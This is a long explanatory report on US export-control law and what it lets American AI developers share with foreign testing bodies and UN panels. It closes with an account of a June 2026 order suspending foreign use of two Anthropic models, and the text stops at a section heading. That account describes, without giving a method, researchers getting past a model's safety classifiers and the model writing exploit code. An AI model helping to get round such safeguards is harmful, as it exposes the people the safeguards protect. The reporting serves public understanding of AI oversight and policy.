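# US national security controls on what American AI developers may share with foreign governments and international bodies

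## What American law counts as exporting AI

The United States restricts some of what American AI developers may share with foreign governments and international bodies, mainly through export law. Congress and the Commerce Department developed that law for machine tools, chips, software and engineering data long before anyone sold access to AI models over the internet. The restrictions matter abroad because American companies make most of the strongest AI systems and hold most of the evidence about what those systems can do. A foreign government that wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network usually has to get the model, or the test results, from the developer.

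### Who asks for evidence, and what they want

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests AI models, usually by agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. The European Commission can demand technical documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who assess AI for member states and need evidence to do so.

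These bodies may want any of five things:

- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them, with the model's design, can run and alter the model. A model whose developer does not publish them is a closed-weight model.
- Model access, which means use of a model by sending it prompts over the internet, without receiving its weights.
- Capability findings, which are results about what a model can do, such as a test score, a discovered weakness or an attack it carried out.
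- Safety documents, in which a developer describes how it tested a model, what safeguards it added and which risks it decided to accept.
- Incident reports, which are accounts of something that went wrong, such as a customer's misuse of a model.

Sharing a model's weights gives a foreign recipient the model itself, and granting access lets the recipient use it. Findings, safety documents and incident reports provide only information about the model, and that difference matters a great deal in export law.

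### From item to license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and some military items.

Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the EAR that lists what nobody may do without a license, a person may export without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one. The exporter has to check whether a prohibition applies, and BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the order in which to check.

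An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes everything located in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it now is, and some foreign products made with American parts, software or technology. It excludes published information, some research, and items that another department alone controls, such as arms (the State Department) and technology for making special nuclear material (the Energy Department). An exporter has no obligations under the EAR for an item outside this scope, and may not need a license even for an item within it.

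The next step is to classify the item using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. Each entry gives the item's export control classification number (ECCN) and the government's reasons for controlling it. BIS controls gravity meters (ECCN 6A007), for example, for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Companies may classify their own products, but a company that misclassifies one still breaks the rules if it exports it without a required license.

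Whether an export needs a license usually depends on its destination as well as its ECCN. The exporter looks up the ECCN's reasons for control on the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons. An X where the country and reason meet means that the export needs a license, unless a license exception in the EAR applies. A few ECCN entries name the destinations directly instead of using the chart.

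An export can also require a license because of who receives the item (the end user) or what they do with it (the end use), even if the item is not on the control list. The rules on end users and end uses cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. One of them, BIS's § 744.22, requires a license for any such item if the exporter knows that it will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or certain other countries. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as BIS (2024) explains in guidance to industry, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out. The rule would not ordinarily apply to exports to a civilian testing institute in London.

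### Deemed exports

A company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has made a deemed export, even if nothing leaves the country, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. The EAR treat the disclosure as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover disclosures to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States. It also does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write.

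A deemed export requires a release. BIS recognizes two kinds of release. In one, a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code. In the other, someone passes on the technology or source code in speech or writing. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay about a model made by the American developer Anthropic, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

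*Deemed Exports*, a University of Pittsburgh compliance guide, counts international organizations and foreign government agencies as foreign persons, so AISI and a UN body both qualify. The nationality of their staff also matters. If a British institute lawfully received controlled American technology and showed it in London to a staff member from a third country, that would be a deemed reexport to the third country. BIS makes exceptions for many regular employees, particularly nationals of a listed group of countries, but an exporter would still have a lot to check before sharing technology with a panel of experts from dozens of countries.

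### A rule for everyone or a letter to one company

BIS can change the license requirements for every exporter by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. It can also impose a new license requirement on a single company's exports by sending that company an is-informed letter. BIS specifies in the letter which items or activities need a license, how it will judge applications and how to apply. According to guidance that BIS issued in 2024, a company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as one that breaches any other license requirement.

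BIS can impose controls faster by notifying a company directly than by issuing a rule. In October 2023 it announced new limits on exports of advanced chips that would take effect on November 17. It then told the chipmaker Nvidia that the requirements applied to its products immediately (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). BIS had also sent letters to Nvidia and other companies in 2022, before its first large chip rule.

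A letter is also private. Anthropic received one in June 2026 that required a license for any foreign national to access two of its models, and the wording became public because Bloomberg printed it four days later.

Under § 744.22, the military-intelligence provision that the Commerce Department cited to Anthropic, BIS can use such a letter to require a license for "any item subject to the EAR", including an item that could otherwise be exported without one. The provision gives BIS no power over anything not subject to the EAR.

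### Published information, fundamental research and test reports

Three gaps in the EAR matter for evidence about AI.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in its August 2026 text, treats unclassified technology or software as "published", and so outside the EAR, when it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be made available through a subscription open to anyone, a public library, an open conference or a public website. Submission to a journal also counts, even when the editors and reviewers are foreign, provided the author intends the work to become public if the journal accepts it. BIS still controls computer files for making guns and certain encryption software, even when they have been published.

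If a developer publicly posts a technical paper, the paper is outside the EAR, even though hostile intelligence services can read it. If the developer instead sends the same paper in confidence to one allied government, any technology in it remains subject to the EAR. The exclusion for published material also helps explain why BIS's 2025 control on weights applied only to closed-weight models.

Fundamental research has its own exclusion in § 734.8. It applies to technology or software that comes out of such research, provided that it is "intended to be published". Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. BIS attaches several notes to this, and three of them bear on AI developers:

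- Once a company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, the technology in them becomes subject to the EAR.
- A researcher who voluntarily submits work to the US government for review before publication keeps the exclusion, so long as the release follows the outcome of the review.
- The exclusion protects what comes out of research and not what goes into it. Controlled technology that a company hands to a laboratory so that the laboratory can do fundamental research stays controlled.

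The last note is awkward for outside testers. An academic team that studies a closed model may be free to publish its results but still need clearance to export the model's weights. The developer's own unpublished test results will rarely qualify, because the company has usually chosen to keep them to itself.

The definition of technology is probably more useful than either exclusion for keeping test reports outside the EAR. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security office (DTSA), reproduces the definition, which covers information "necessary for" the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The information can take any form, including a table or a conversation. Information that does not meet the definition is not subject to the EAR, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts.

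A test report is therefore not automatically controlled technology. A score on a hacking test records what a model did, and nobody needs it to build, run or repair the model. The same is true of an incident report that gives dates, damage and the developer's response. A safety document may well contain technology if it describes in detail how a developer trained a model or built its safeguards. Even then, the exporter would need a license only if an ECCN or some other license trigger applied, and EAR99 technology can go to most countries without a license.

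A report can also contain dangerous model outputs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some outputs could themselves be technology, if they are information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. On that reading, an appendix containing a working attack program written by the model could count as technology, so a cautious developer could state that the model wrote the program without including it.

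### Five ways to restrain sharing

Export law is only one of the tools the government can use to restrict what AI developers share abroad. These tools differ in whom they bind and in what a company risks by ignoring them.

| Restraint | Whom it binds | What the public sees | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Every exporter | The full text | Administrative or criminal penalties |
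| Order to one company | The company that receives it | Often nothing, unless someone discloses the order | The same penalties |
| Secrecy law | Those whom a statute, a clearance or a secrecy order covers | Usually the law, seldom the information | Prosecution, loss of clearances or contracts |
| Informal request | Nobody | Whatever the two sides choose to disclose | Official displeasure, perhaps a binding order later |
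| Diplomatic position | Nobody | Usually a speech, a vote or a statement | No legal penalty |

General rules on AI are recent. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the first controls on model weights to existing controls on chips. In November 2026, BIS issued another general rule, on remote access to advanced chips and servers, to stop buyers from evading shipment limits by renting computers in third countries (BIS 2026).

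Unlike the EAR, secrecy law restricts disclosure mainly because of what the information would reveal, and the recipient's country is secondary. The government can classify its own information and put secrecy orders on patent applications. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7* quotes a policy that makes classification the way to control the results of federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. That policy covers research the government pays for, so it does not settle what happens to a discovery that a private AI company makes with its own money.

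Informal requests are the hardest to judge from outside, since a company that complies looks much like one that decided on its own. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, a second AI developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. No license requirement was involved, and the company called the arrangement a short-term step. But it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model and sent its letter only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

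In its everyday work, BIS sometimes takes a milder step and asks a company to watch for a particular customer and hold any order from it. The request is not itself a license requirement, but a company that helps can expect credit in a later enforcement case, even an unrelated one, and a company that exports despite an unresolved warning can expect harsher treatment.

A diplomatic position has even less legal force. If American diplomats oppose a UN body on AI, a company commits no offense by briefing that body. It may decide against it for commercial reasons, to avoid annoying its own government.

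### Weights, a login and a table of scores

An American developer that wants to help a civilian testing institute in a friendly country could send it a copy of a closed model's weights, a login, or a table of test scores.

The weights are unpublished and of American origin, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. Sending them abroad is an ordinary export. Showing them to the institute's staff at the developer's office in California would instead raise the deemed-export question. Under the EAR, storing unclassified technology abroad with end-to-end encryption is not an export if the storage is outside a listed group of countries, but giving the institute the key would count as a release.

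Whether the export needs a license is less clear. The AI Diffusion Rule created an ECCN, 4E091, for certain advanced weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. But in April 2026, BIS's copy of the EAR still contained a provision on weights that refers to 4E091. A careful exporter would want BIS to say in writing whether the text of the EAR or the non-enforcement policy governs, and would then check the end user, the end use, and whether any is-informed letter named the model.

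The developer has to determine whether giving the institute a login is an export. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the institute's staff send prompts and receive answers. In 2009 BIS concluded that a company selling computing capacity over the internet was not exporting, because it sent the customer no commodity, software or technology covered by the EAR. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, however, rests on the assumption that a foreign person's access to an AI model can be a release.

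The EAR also restrict the transfer of "access information", which BIS defines as information that opens encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as passwords and network access codes. A password that unlocked a file of weights would fit that definition. One that only lets a tester type questions into the model would fit it only if using the model reveals the technology inside, which is the same unresolved dispute. It is also unsettled whether the model's answers count as technology in their own right. On Rozenshtein's argument they might, depending on what the testers asked for.

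If the table of scores lists only tests and results, it almost certainly contains no technology, and the EAR do not apply to it. They also do not apply if the developer has already published the table, even if it contains technology. American persons may not support foreign weapons programs or certain countries' military intelligence, even with items outside the EAR, but a friendly country's civilian institute is neither. To keep the table from the institute, an official would have to find a secrecy law that covered it or ask the developer not to send it.

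## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

BIS first put AI models on the Commerce Control List in the last week of the Biden administration. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025 (90 Fed. Reg. 4544). The rule had taken effect two days earlier, but exporters had until May 15 to comply.

Most of the rule concerned chips. BIS required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and sorted destinations into three groups. Buyers in 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally keep buying without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, along with Macau, BIS continued to presume that it would deny a license. Every other country got a fixed allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027, which its government could at most double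 by giving the United States security assurances. The control on model weights was a smaller addition that used the same list of 18 places.

### Why BIS wanted to control weights

A model's design and code produce meaningless output without its weights. A rival that copies the design still has to train the weights, which BIS estimated would take several months or more on thousands of advanced chips. BIS already restricted the chips, so anyone who obtained finished weights would get around that restriction.

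Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. A developer that serves a model over the internet can make it refuse to help with a biological weapon, but cannot enforce that refusal in a copy on someone else's computer. BIS cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

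BIS was also concerned about theft. Because weights are a file that anyone can copy and send anywhere instantly, it argued that a single diversion could give a hostile actor permanent access to a model. It saw some risk even when the recipient was a vetted organization in an allied country with strong export controls. The concern applies to foreign testers as much as to customers, because a copy held by a testing institute could also be stolen.

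A license requirement can guard against theft only by limiting how many lawful copies exist abroad and setting conditions on how their holders store them. It would not have made a developer's servers in California harder to break into. BIS also hoped the rule would give the government time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

In January 2025, BIS deliberately added no restrictions on remote use of models, which it treated as the safer alternative to exporting weights. It expected people abroad to keep using even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". However, its June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted remote use.

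### Which models the control covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS had no direct measure of how dangerous a model was, so it used training computation as a proxy and committed to considering better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 because smaller models were already on servers around the world and had foreign equivalents. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

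BIS explained the count with a simple network of N weights. Each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to pass forward through the network and another 4N to pass back through it, which is the step that works out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. By that formula, a language model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion fragments of text as training data would need

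6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

and the control would cover it. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments would need 1.2 × 10^25, well below the line.

Later fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, BIS required the developer to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well. Without these requirements, a developer could have trained a small model on the answers of a very large one and exported the small one freely.

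### Why open weights were exempt

Published technology is outside the EAR, and BIS described the exemption for open weights as its general practice. It also defended the exemption on the merits, saying that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small firms build products on them, and independent groups use them to research safety and defenses against cyberattacks.

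One benefit of open models, according to BIS, is that governments and independent researchers can assess the risks themselves. Only the developer, parties that negotiate access, and thieves can use a closed model's weights. BIS thus recognized that outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to study a closed model, and its rule added a second condition for evaluators abroad.

4E091 also exempted some closed models, because BIS saw no point in controlling weights less capable than those anyone could download. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. A developer could apply the test itself, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), or ask BIS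 for a ruling.

A developer could also have escaped the control by publishing its weights. BIS promised to keep watching open models in case the risks grew.

### Foreign models and foreign recipients

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some models made abroad. If a developer outside the United States trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too. BIS reasoned that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. A French company with a covered model would have needed an American license to send the weights to a Brazilian bank, and a foreign government could not have avoided the rule simply by turning to a French developer.

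BIS also warned American cloud companies that renting out computers to train a covered model for a company headquartered outside the listed places was a red flag that the weights might be exported illegally. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and, if an export was likely, apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one.

The license requirement for weights applied to every destination, but the presumption of denial was narrower. The preamble was inconsistent about its scope, announcing a presumption of denial for "every license application" and, a page later, a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. The regulatory text, which binds exporters unlike the preamble, applied the presumption of denial only to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents,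 has a plain-text copy of the rule, titled *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

BIS created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which let an exporter send covered weights without a license to an organization headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 listed places. The organization could store the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if the storage met American security standards.

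### A server at the British institute

The license requirement was worldwide, so unless an exception applied, an American developer would have needed a license to put covered weights on a server that AISI runs in Britain, where AISI staff could examine the model directly.

License Exception AIA probably covered a transfer of model weights to a British government body, so the developer could have sent them without asking BIS first. The exception was open to "entities" headquartered in listed places, which included Britain, and the text did not limit that word to companies. By contrast, BIS expressly limited another exception in the same rule, for chip manufacturing, to private-sector users.

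The storage conditions would have been the harder part. They were due to apply from January 15, 2026, and AGORA's copy sets them out in detail:

- The data center had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An assessor with American accreditation had to confirm this every year and make the certification available to BIS.
- The rooms housing the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
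- The weights had to sit on machines that no other organization used. The operator had to limit how fast information could leave through every interface, to prevent anyone from extracting the weights gradually.
- The operator had to vet staff and run a program against insider threats. It was to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

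A British government body would therefore not have needed an American license, but would have had to run its server room to American rules and let an American-accredited assessor check it. Some of these precautions are sensible for any holder of such weights. For a testing institute, the burden of meeting all of them might still have outweighed the benefit of having the weights on its own premises.

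Nationality would have mattered less than it usually does with controlled technology, because BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports and reexports to permanent regular employees of organizations based in listed places. The institute could therefore have shown the weights to an Indian citizen on its permanent staff, but the waiver might not have covered a visiting academic.

An older exception, GOV, might have let developers avoid the storage conditions. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, in its June 2026 text, allows exports of most items to agencies of "cooperating governments", including Britain's, for official use. But GOV excludes some categories of item, and BIS had written in the preamble to the 2025 rule that AIA was the only exception available for 4E091. A developer that relied on GOV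 would therefore have been acting against BIS's stated reading of the rule. Applying for a license would have been safer, and the application would probably have had a presumption of approval.

### A server at a UN body

The same transfer to a UN body would have been much harder. License Exception GOV's provision for cooperating governments extends to civil organizations whose members are all cooperating governments, such as the European Space Agency. It does not cover the United Nations, which the eCFR text lists as ineligible because its members include other governments.

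Whether AIA applied would have depended on where the body had its headquarters. Switzerland was not on the list, so a UN agency based in Geneva, such as the International Telecommunication Union, would have needed a license and faced a presumption of denial.

The UN has its headquarters in New York, and the list included the United States, so a literal reading of AIA might have covered a panel that was part of the UN, even if its server was in Geneva. BIS probably did not intend this. It chose the listed places because their governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and their firms could use AI to advance interests they shared with the United States. The UN, whose members include China and Russia, hardly fits that reasoning. A cautious developer would have asked BIS first.

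The security conditions would also have required a UN body to keep anyone who had worked for the Chinese government out of the data center unless escorted, and a body that recruits worldwide may well employ such people. The 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel come from many countries, and as outside experts they may not count as permanent regular employees of anyone covered by the waiver. Letting them inspect the weights could have raised a separate license question for each nationality, even if the server were in New York, because of the rule on deemed exports.

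One other route seems to have been open to both the British institute and the UN. Despite the preamble's claim about AIA, the regulatory text appears to have left weights eligible for a part of GOV that lets a company export items in support of a lawful US government program with a foreign government or international organization. The program must be in operation, the company must have a contract with a US department, and the head of the department responsible, or a designee, must authorize use of the exception in writing. A UN panel could have received weights this way only if the US government had decided to sponsor the project. GOV had no standing provisions for people who test AI like those it has for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors.

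### How the rule ended

Exporters never had to comply with the rule, because in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind it and told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on May 15. BIS promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule at a later date, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

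The Trump administration argued that the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements, held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. The complaint about allies had merit, since the first tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, as well as Israel, Switzerland and India. Industry and several partner governments had also protested.

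These objections mostly concerned chips. The caps on computing power affected every country that hoped to build large data centers, whereas the control on weights affected a few developers that, according to BIS, already guarded their weights closely. The weights control would mainly have burdened a developer that wanted to store weights in a foreign-owned data center outside the listed places to serve customers there. The administration could have dropped the caps and kept 4E091, perhaps with a longer list of allies. It did not say in its announcement what would happen to the weights control.

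The announcement did not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, so for the next 18 months exporters faced a written license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about which parts of the rule remained valid. The weights control was still in the regulations, but unenforced, when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

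BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the 2025 rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS also confirmed there that it had never enforced the 2025 rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091 and several license exceptions. BIS kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips, including the exception for chip manufacturing. Its press release credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule but did not mention the rescission.

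### What the November 2026 rule controls

The new rule requires an exporter to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, about 1.5 percent of what the 2025 rule would have allotted to a whole country in the middle group. Operators must add up the capacity of data centers they have linked to work as one.

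The control also applies after delivery. A data center needs a license if it later starts serving such customers, and one that already served them in November 2026 has 90 days to get a license to continue. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from these license requirements.

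In its explanation, BIS discusses models mainly as a reason for controlling chips, because foreign companies could use rented computing power to train and run models that help with weapons, espionage or disinformation. Neither that explanation nor Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes mentions a new license requirement for exporting model weights.

### What still limits the export of weights

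Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, though they no longer have their own entry. They are EAR99 items unless another entry describes them. For example, a developer that trained a model specifically for hacking might have to consider the entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software", but that entry seems unlikely to cover a general-purpose model.

Controls on end users and end uses still apply, as do embargoes and BIS's list of restricted organizations. BIS has largely lost jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on American chips, because its claim to them applied only to items under 4E091.

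The change makes a transfer to the British institute legally easier than it would have been under the 2025 rule. The developer would ordinarily need no license, and the EAR no longer require a windowless server room or an accredited assessor. A transfer to a UN body no longer faces a presumption of denial, although the developer would still have to check who would receive the weights and where. In both cases the developer may refuse for its own reasons, such as the fear of theft that led BIS to write the rule.

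The developer also has less certainty than it would have had under the 2025 rule, which set out in advance which weights needed a license and which recipients were exempt. BIS can still require a license for one company's weights by is-informed letter, and the letter need not include an exception for an ally's testing institute.

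## The June 2026 order against foreign use of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter barring it from letting any foreign person use its two newest models without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick exempted a list of American organizations two weeks later and withdrew the controls on June 30. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

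### One model in two versions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block answers that could help an attacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to the vetted companies and agencies in Project Glasswing, a program in which they use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

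The government knew the launch was coming. In the preceding weeks, American officials, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection.

Relations were already poor, however. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A second quarrel concerned foreign users of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that were to get access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added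 about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. It cut that company off when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic was therefore already clearing many of its foreign Mythos users with Washington in the spring, when no rule required it to.

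### Nine hours on June 12

The immediate cause of the order was a report from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

According to a source at Anthropic, the government first called at 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day. Officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and offered no details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

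Lutnick required a license for sending either model abroad and for releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that Lutnick's letter did not need their approval and went through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

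In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. BIS has to assert this risk to use § 744.22. Lutnick did not explain what those services could do with the models or how they would get them. Officials separately told Anthropic that they had acted because of the bypass.

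On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing information. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) requested the factual basis for the order and the technical tests behind it. It also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

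### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic already blocked users in China by estimating their location from their internet connections. The order applied according to nationality and immigration status, which Anthropic cannot determine from a connection, so it could not distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American at the next desk. Even checking passports would not have been enough, because permanent residents of the United States hold foreign passports but do not count as foreign persons.

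Business customers made the problem harder because a bank or software company may give thousands of employees access through one account, and Anthropic would have had to rely on each customer to keep its foreign staff out. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. With criminal penalties possible for any mistake, switching off both models was the only safe way to comply that evening. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have built a way to check users' nationality and kept serving Americans.

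Lutnick may have wanted this outcome. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to that account, Amodei said the order meant the company could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If that was his aim, he used export law to recall a product inside the United States. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Mayer Brown reports that one Anthropic customer sued, arguing among other things that the export order exceeded the government's legal authority.

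### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models on June 12 and that the letter followed when the company did not. They disagree about how serious the problem was and whether the company refused to deal with it.

David Sacks, who still advises Trump on technology, said Amodei had turned down a reasonable request to fix or withdraw the model. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute and said the administration had acted reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness" and said Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close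 to Anthropic said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Officials could also point to Anthropic's own warnings, made over several months, that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. If the warnings were right, a way to bypass the safeguards was alarming even if the people who found it had done nothing harmful with it.

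Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, 2026, distinguished narrow bypasses, which get a model to do one kind of thing it should have refused, from universal bypasses, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 and that no developer could prevent every narrow one. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

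Anthropic later tested whether Fable 5 had provided help that other models could not. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration code. On this evidence, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could already get from a Chinese model.

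Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of question that network defenders ask every day.

Anthropic had a stake in these results, but none of the officials quoted in June offered technical evidence against them. The published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same bypass might have revealed more when applied to harder targets. To test this, thezvi proposes taking a flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot, and seeing whether someone using the bypass on Fable 5 gets any further than someone using a weaker model. He doubts that they would, though he also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards.

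The bypass also does not explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. That version never had Fable 5's full safeguards and went only to vetted organizations, so a way around those safeguards gave no new reason to cut the organizations off. The earlier concern about the South Korean company is a better explanation, because it was about who was getting Mythos. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports a third explanation from an official, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, possibly within a few weeks. Even a complete fix for the bypass would not have met that condition.

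Kessler gave Congress another version in July, saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have believed that and still thought the remaining risk too high if the model itself was dangerous enough. Nobody outside the government can check this without seeing the evaluation.

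### Who lost access

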